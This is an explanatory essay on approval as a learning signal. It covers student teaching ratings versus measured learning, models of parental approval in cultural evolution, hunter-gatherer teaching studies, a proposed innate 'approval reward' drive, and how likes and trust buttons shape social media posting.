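*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning* (2019), by Louis Deslauriers and colleagues at Harvard, compared students' impressions of a class with their test results. Students in an introductory physics course attended two special classes on different topics. In one they listened to a polished lecture, and in the other they tried to solve the problems in small groups before the instructor explained the solutions. The researchers varied which students got which method for each topic, and both methods used the same slides and handouts.

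After each class, students rated how much they felt they had learned and took a multiple-choice test that their instructor had not seen. After the group work, they scored about 0.46 standard deviations higher on the test but rated their learning about 0.56 standard deviations lower. If the department had used these ratings to choose between the two methods, it would have picked the one that taught students less.

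Deslauriers and colleagues attribute the mismatch partly to fluency. A smooth explanation makes the material seem easy, and a novice can mistake following the explanation for being able to do the work alone. Struggling with a problem feels like failure, even when it helps. Students were also less used to working this way, which may have temporarily lowered their ratings.

The researchers found some evidence that students can learn to judge group work better. In a later semester, an instructor began the course by explaining why group work may feel less productive than it is. By the end, about 65% of students said their view of its effectiveness had improved. The main experiment took place at one selective university and tested students immediately after two classes, so it does not show how much they remembered months later.

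#### Ratings and later courses

*Does Professor Quality Matter?* (Scott Carrell and James West, 2010) followed students for longer, using records of more than 10,000 students at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to professors in its compulsory courses, and all sections of a course use the same syllabus and exams. Good students therefore can't choose popular professors, and professors can't win favour by setting easier exams. Because later courses are compulsory too, Carrell and West could see how well each professor's former students did in the next course.

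Professors whose students did well in the introductory course tended to get higher ratings, but their higher ratings went with worse results in the follow-on courses. Less experienced professors tended to raise students' marks in the first course, while more experienced and better-qualified ones tended to raise them in later courses. Students seem to have given higher ratings to teaching that helped them with the coming exam and lower ratings to teaching that helped them afterwards.

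Carrell and West suggest that less experienced professors may keep closely to the exam material, while experienced ones may go beyond it and give students a deeper understanding. They also suggest that students who got disappointing marks in the first course may have worked harder in the next. Either way, students gave their ratings too early to take account of their later results. Michela Braga and colleagues found a similar negative relationship at Bocconi University in Milan, so the result is not limited to a military academy.

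#### The pooled evidence and its critics

For decades, the main evidence in favour of student ratings came from courses with many sections, in which different instructors prepare students for the same exam. If students can recognise good teaching, sections that give their instructor higher ratings should get higher marks. In 1981 Peter Cohen combined such studies and found an average correlation of 0.43, which would mean that differences in ratings account for about 18% (0.43 squared) of the differences in exam results between sections.

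Bob Uttl, Carmela White and Daniela Wong Gonzalez re-examined this evidence in *Meta-analysis of Faculty's Teaching Effectiveness* (2017) and found that the high average depended on small studies. In a course with five sections, the correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so if researchers or journals favour significant results, the published small studies will greatly exaggerate the relationship. The larger studies showed little or no correlation. In their own analysis of 97 multi-section studies, Uttl and colleagues found no significant relationship between ratings and learning, and estimated that ratings account for at most 1% of the differences in learning.

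Defenders of ratings object to using exams as the standard for judging them. Herbert Marsh and Lawrence Roche argued in 1997 that effective teaching has many sides and that no single measure, including an exam, captures them all. A course may also aim to interest students in a subject or teach them to argue about it, and students are well placed to report whether an instructor was organised, explained things clearly or was available for help. In their view, well-designed questionnaires measure these things reliably, but a single overall score loses much of the information.

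The design of multi-section studies may also hide a real relationship. When all instructors use the same syllabus and textbook, their teaching may differ too little to affect exam results much. Students might still recognise a terrible teacher, even if their ratings can't separate the good from the very good. So a correlation near zero doesn't prove that ratings contain no information about teaching. But this limitation doesn't explain the negative relationship between ratings and later results that Carrell and West found, and it does little to justify using small differences in ratings to decide promotions.

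Marsh and Roche also report that ratings improve teaching more when a consultant helps the instructor interpret them and choose what to change. A lecturer cannot tell from a low clarity score which explanation was confusing, but someone who has seen the class may be able to point it out.

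## Approval in cultural transmission and on social media

Children can learn grammar largely by listening, with little help from approval. Lessons such as which mushrooms are poisonous or why hunters keep quiet are harder to learn that way. The researchers Laureano Castro and Miguel Toro argue that human culture became reliable only when our ancestors began to approve and disapprove of what their children did.

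### Parents as assessors

Many animals learn from one another, but unlike people, they rarely build on what earlier generations learned. Castro, Medina and Toro (2004), in *Hominid cultural transmission and the evolution of language*, attribute part of this difference to how parents behave. A chimpanzee infant watches its mother intently while she solves a problem, but she does not watch the infant in return. Young vervet monkeys make many mistakes when they start to give alarm calls, but researchers who observed them at length never saw an adult correct them.

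Children rarely learn by imitation what adults have learned to avoid, because they see nothing to copy. A parent can teach a child to avoid something, such as a poisonous mushroom, by scolding, which does the child much less harm than eating the mushroom would. Approval can also keep a child working at something whose benefit comes too late for the child to notice.

Castro and Toro (2002), in *Cultural transmission and the capacity to approve or disapprove of offspring's behaviour*, used a mathematical model to compare four hypothetical types of individual:

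| Type | Learns by trial and error | Imitates | Approves or disapproves of its offspring's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only-learner | Yes | No | No |
| Imitator | Yes | Yes | No |
| Only-assessor | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assessor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trial and error takes time and can be dangerous. Imitation avoids some of that time and danger, but the imitator may copy the wrong behaviour. Approval takes parents' time and energy, although the same attention can guide several behaviours at once.

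The assessor does best and the only-learner does worst when the learned behaviour is beneficial. When it is harmful, the only-assessor does best and the assessor can be the worst of the four, though in some conditions the assessor still does better than the imitator and even the only-learner. The only-assessor probably does better than the assessor here because its children would have to discover a harmful behaviour for themselves, while the assessor's children can copy it.

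According to Castro and Toro, assessors succeed because their children behave more like them, which speeds up natural selection. Suppose half the families in a population follow a practice that lets them raise 20% more children than the others. If all children do as their parents did, 54.5% of the next generation will follow the practice. If only 60% of children do as their parents did and the rest do the opposite, the share will be 50.9%. Similarly, if the practice leaves families with 20% fewer children, its share will fall to 44.4% if all children do as their parents did, but only to 48.9% if 60% do.

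Approval therefore passes on a harmful practice as faithfully as a useful one. Selection by consequences removes the error, because families with the harmful practice leave fewer descendants. This works only if some families behave differently, so selection can't remove a harmful practice if every parent approves of it and passes it on.

Castro and colleagues point out that adults no longer under their parents' influence can also reconsider a behaviour if its results disappoint them. But they have to notice the results, and approval is most useful when a behaviour's results are hard to notice. The theory also requires a fairly stable environment, since parents can only approve of what worked in their own time.

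### A simulation in which parents never approve a mistake

In *Teaching and the origin of the normativity*, Castro, Castro-Nogueira and Toro (2024) simulated a population of 100 individuals who could learn two beneficial and two harmful behaviours. Everyone noticed the effects of one behaviour of each kind, while the effects of the other two were noticed only 20% of the time. Individuals dropped any behaviour that brought no noticeable benefit, unless a parent approved of it.

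Each behaviour could also become more complex over the generations, up to level 5. An individual's fitness, which set the chance of becoming a parent, was

100 + 4 × (levels of the two beneficial behaviours) − 4 × (levels of the two harmful ones)

In a population of assessors, both beneficial behaviours reached level 5 and both harmful ones disappeared, so average fitness was 140. Average fitness was only 120.3 in a population that could imitate but did not approve or disapprove. About 18.4 points of the 19.7-point difference came from the beneficial behaviour whose effects were hard to notice. Most people in the second population gave it up, and it reached a level of only 0.39. Disapproval of the harmful behaviours contributed less than one point.

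The advantage remained when assessor parents lost 10% of their fitness while raising young children, which lowered the assessors' average to 138.4. When assessors arose by mutation in a population without them, they grew to about 70% of the population.

However, the simulation assumes that parents never approve of a harmful behaviour, so their false positive rate is zero. They either recognise the harm or stop the behaviour without forming an opinion of it. The simulation therefore shows how much accurate approval could help, but not how accurate real parents are.

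Suppose some assessor parents wrongly approve of a harmful behaviour at level 1, which lowers fitness from 140 to 136, and their descendants keep approving of it. If every child follows its parents and chance plays no part, a rough calculation suggests that the ratio of families with the behaviour to families without it takes about 24 generations to halve. At level 5, the behaviour lowers fitness to 120, and the ratio halves in four or five generations. Selection therefore removes the mildest errors most slowly, and people are also least likely to notice them.

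Castro and colleagues acknowledge in the same paper that approval can preserve arbitrary customs, such as wearing earrings, and traditions whose claims are hard to check. They add that such customs may help a group define its identity. Such a custom could be useful for a reason unrelated to what its followers believe about it.

### Rival explanations

Other researchers think human culture arose mainly through imitation. The psychologist Michael Tomasello argues that people became much better imitators once they understood that others have intentions. *The evolution of culture From primate social learning to human culture* (2004) responds that better imitation was "necessary but not enough", and that approval made learning easier and more accurate.

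Imitation can preserve useless behaviour without any approval. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature* reviews experiments in which someone demonstrates how to get a reward out of a device and includes some steps that do nothing. When the device is built so that these steps are visibly unnecessary, chimpanzees tend to skip them, but children still copy them. The survival of a useless custom is therefore not evidence that parents approved of it.

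Copying also needs some check on what gets copied. In a model by Alan Rogers, individuals who only copy do not raise a population's average fitness. As copiers become more common, they copy one another more often, and fewer individuals learn directly from the environment. Later models include learners who copy first but learn for themselves if the copied behaviour fails. Testing copied behaviour in this way is another form of selection by consequences, and it can work much faster than differences in reproduction.

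*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* agrees that approval helped to transmit norms, but argues that this required no special mental ability because approval and disapproval could have worked as ordinary rewards and punishments. They also immediately follow the behavior, whereas a farmer whose crop fails months after planting may not know whether the cause was the seed, soil, weather or planting method.

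The same paper notes that approval is a reliable guide only if the interests of the approver and the learner are at least partly aligned. A farmer has no reason to teach his child a bad method, but he might mislead a rival. Aligned interests prevent deception, but the approver can still be honestly mistaken.

Some evidence for the importance of parents is also ambiguous. Children may resemble their parents because of shared genes rather than learning, and studies of cultural transmission have often failed to separate the two causes. Some customs vary mainly between groups and hardly at all between families in the same group, and learning from parents alone cannot explain this pattern.

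Castro and colleagues (2024) review experiments in which three-year-olds watched an adult perform an unfamiliar action and then objected when a puppet did it differently, although nobody had told them there was a right way. The experimenters concluded that young children readily see social norms in what adults do. Castro and colleagues think the children were trying to teach the puppet. On either interpretation, the children disapproved of a departure from what they had seen without knowing whether the original action served any purpose.

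### What field studies have measured

Hewlett and Roulette (2016), in *Teaching in hunter–gatherer infancy*, tested some anthropologists' claim that teaching is rare outside societies with schools. They studied the Aka, who live by hunting and gathering in central Africa, and filmed ten infants aged 12 to 14 months for about an hour each. They counted 169 acts of teaching, many of which lasted only a few seconds.

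Feedback made up less than a quarter of these acts. Caregivers gave positive feedback 12 times, for example by smiling or making a happy sound when an infant danced. They gave negative feedback 27 times, often because an infant had hit someone, taken too much food or handled something dangerously. To teach practical skills, such as cutting with a knife or digging for yams, they mostly drew the infant's attention to the task or demonstrated it.

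The assessor models focus on parents, but Aka infants also learned from other people what not to do. Adults other than the parents gave 14 of the 27 negative responses, mothers gave nine, and older children gave four. Fathers gave none, although they gave five of the 12 positive responses.

The study shows that feedback occurs in a society without formal teaching, but it can't show whether the feedback was right. Hewlett and Roulette defined positive feedback as a response to a good performance, so a smile at a bad performance would not have counted. They did not systematically measure what the infants learned. They filmed mostly while adults were relaxing in camp, which probably increased the amount of teaching. A civil war kept them from returning to film more families.

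*Teaching and the acquisition of complex and opaque cultural skills and knowledge* (Bira, Hewlett and Hagen, 2026) compared two peoples of southern Ethiopia. The Nyangatom are herders whose society gives authority to older generations, while the Koygu are more egalitarian and identify as hunters. The researchers followed 60 children aged 3 to 18 for two hours each, excluded one who was ill, and recorded 341 occasions when a child learned something.

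Nyangatom children were more likely to learn from their parents, while Koygu children were more likely to learn from siblings and other children. A theory that relies on parental approval may therefore describe the Nyangatom better than the Koygu.

Bira and colleagues also asked what people use teaching for. They distinguished complex skills, such as making a boat, from "opaque" knowledge that a child cannot work out by watching, such as social norms, kinship terms and the uses of medicinal plants. Learning that involved teaching was 15 percentage points more likely to concern opaque knowledge than learning by other means, and 8.4 points less likely to concern complex skills. This fits the idea that teaching is most useful for things people cannot learn by watching.

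But the researchers recorded feedback as one of 12 forms of teaching and then combined them all, so the analysis can't separate praise and blame from storytelling, demonstrations or commands. They also did not test whether the lessons were accurate.

Accuracy also means different things within the opaque category. Nyangatom children learn gestures of respect partly from immediate feedback when they get them wrong. A gesture is respectful if the community accepts it as respectful, so the community's approval largely determines what is correct. But whether a medicinal plant helps the patient doesn't depend on what the community believes. Approval can teach both kinds of lesson equally well, but only the lesson about the plant can be wrong without anyone in the community noticing, and counting how often people give feedback would not reveal the error.

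### An innate reward for approval?

These theories depend on learners caring about approval. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposes that people have an innate drive he calls "approval reward". In his account, the brain produces a pleasant signal when someone we like or admire seems to feel good about us or what we are doing, and an unpleasant one when that person seems to disapprove. Imagining the reaction produces a weaker version of the signal, and Byrnes suspects that many people do this thousands of times a day.

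This would explain why people often follow norms even when nobody is watching, and why they follow some people's norms and ignore others'. A 13-year-old may copy 17-year-olds and find 40-year-olds embarrassing, regardless of which group gives better advice. The drive can make people helpful, but Byrnes also blames it for sugar-coating, lying and sycophancy.

The proposed reward depends on what we think others feel, so people can also get more of it without changing their behaviour, by changing who evaluates them or what their evaluators know. Someone whose friends disapprove of a hobby may stop mentioning it or find new friends. Powerful people can surround themselves with flatterers.

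One reader objected that the drive could explain why people obey norms but not why they began to enforce them. If nobody had ever punished dishonesty, onlookers would have no reason to think that someone who punishes a liar values honesty, so the punisher should earn no approval. Byrnes replied that punishment could start with ordinary anger at people who make our lives worse. Once onlookers learn to read anger as a sign of what someone values, people can display it to win approval. The reader found this plausible but wanted more detail on how people come to see others as friends or enemies.

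The larger difficulty is a lack of direct evidence. Byrnes attributes the drive to groups of neurons that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified. He also accepts that a rival theory, in which people ultimately seek prestige, predicts roughly the same behaviour. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* suggests that approval might also become rewarding through experience, if general learning processes are enough to make people respond to it.

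### Likes and outrage

Much of the approval people get online comes from strangers, who rarely suffer for liking a false post. A parent who approves of a dangerous habit may have to nurse a sick child, which could correct the mistake. Such consequences are weaker online, while approval arrives within seconds and everyone can see how much a post has received.

In 2021, William Brady and colleagues studied how likes and shares affect expressions of moral outrage. They used a program to identify outrage in 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. People who had received more likes and shares than usual for expressing outrage tended to express more of it afterwards. The effect was small. Twice the usual feedback on one day was associated with about 2 to 3% more outrage the next day, though small effects can add up over many days and users.

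A news event could have increased both the outrage and the likes, so the researchers also ran two experiments with 240 participants in total. The results supported the conclusion that positive feedback makes people more likely to express outrage. People also adapted to their network's norms. In ideologically extreme networks, where outrage was already common, users responded less to feedback on their own posts.

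Brady and colleagues measured how approval changes what people express, not whether their posts were true. A furious post about a real injustice may be entirely accurate. The study's results show that people can learn from likes, but what they learn depends on what other users like.

*Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news organisations and politicians. Users were consistently more likely to share posts about the opposing political side than posts about the author's own side. Language about the opposing side was associated with an increase in shares 4.8 times as large as the increase associated with negative emotional language. Shares are an imperfect measure of approval, since people also share posts to criticise them, and the study did not test whether the popular posts were less accurate.

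*Twitter (X) use predicts substantial changes in well-being, polarization, sense of belonging* compared the same people at different times and found that Twitter use was associated with a 0.19 standard deviation increase in reported outrage. This does not isolate the effect of likes, because what people read may have angered them, or anger may have led them to open Twitter.

### Buttons that ask about trust

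A like can mean that a post is true, funny, well written or on the reader's side. In 2023, Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot tested the effect of adding buttons with a narrower meaning. In six experiments with 951 participants, they added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to the usual "like" and "dislike" on simulated social media platforms.

Participants' trust and distrust clicks distinguished true posts from false ones better than their likes and dislikes did. When people received trust and distrust as feedback on what they shared, the proportion of true posts they passed on also rose relative to the proportion of false ones, and their engagement did not fall. The same kind of social reward therefore had a better effect when it depended more closely on truth.

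The question evaluators are asked can affect how well their responses separate true posts from false ones, even if the evaluators learn nothing new. Suppose a user sees 100 true posts and 100 false ones, and half of each group favours the user's political side. The user can tell true from false 70% of the time. If the user likes every post that favours their side, 50 true and 50 false posts get a like, so the likes contain no information about truth. If the user instead clicks "trust" on every post that seems true, 70 true posts and 30 false ones get the click.

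But the new question does not help users detect errors, so a false post that looks true to most people would still earn their trust.

The experiments also don't show how the buttons would work on a real platform. Participants had little to gain by misusing them, whereas political supporters might click "distrust" on accurate posts that hurt their side. People might also learn to write posts that seem trustworthy, as some now write posts that attract likes. To find out, researchers would need to test the buttons on a real platform for months and independently check whether the posts that earn trust continue to be true.
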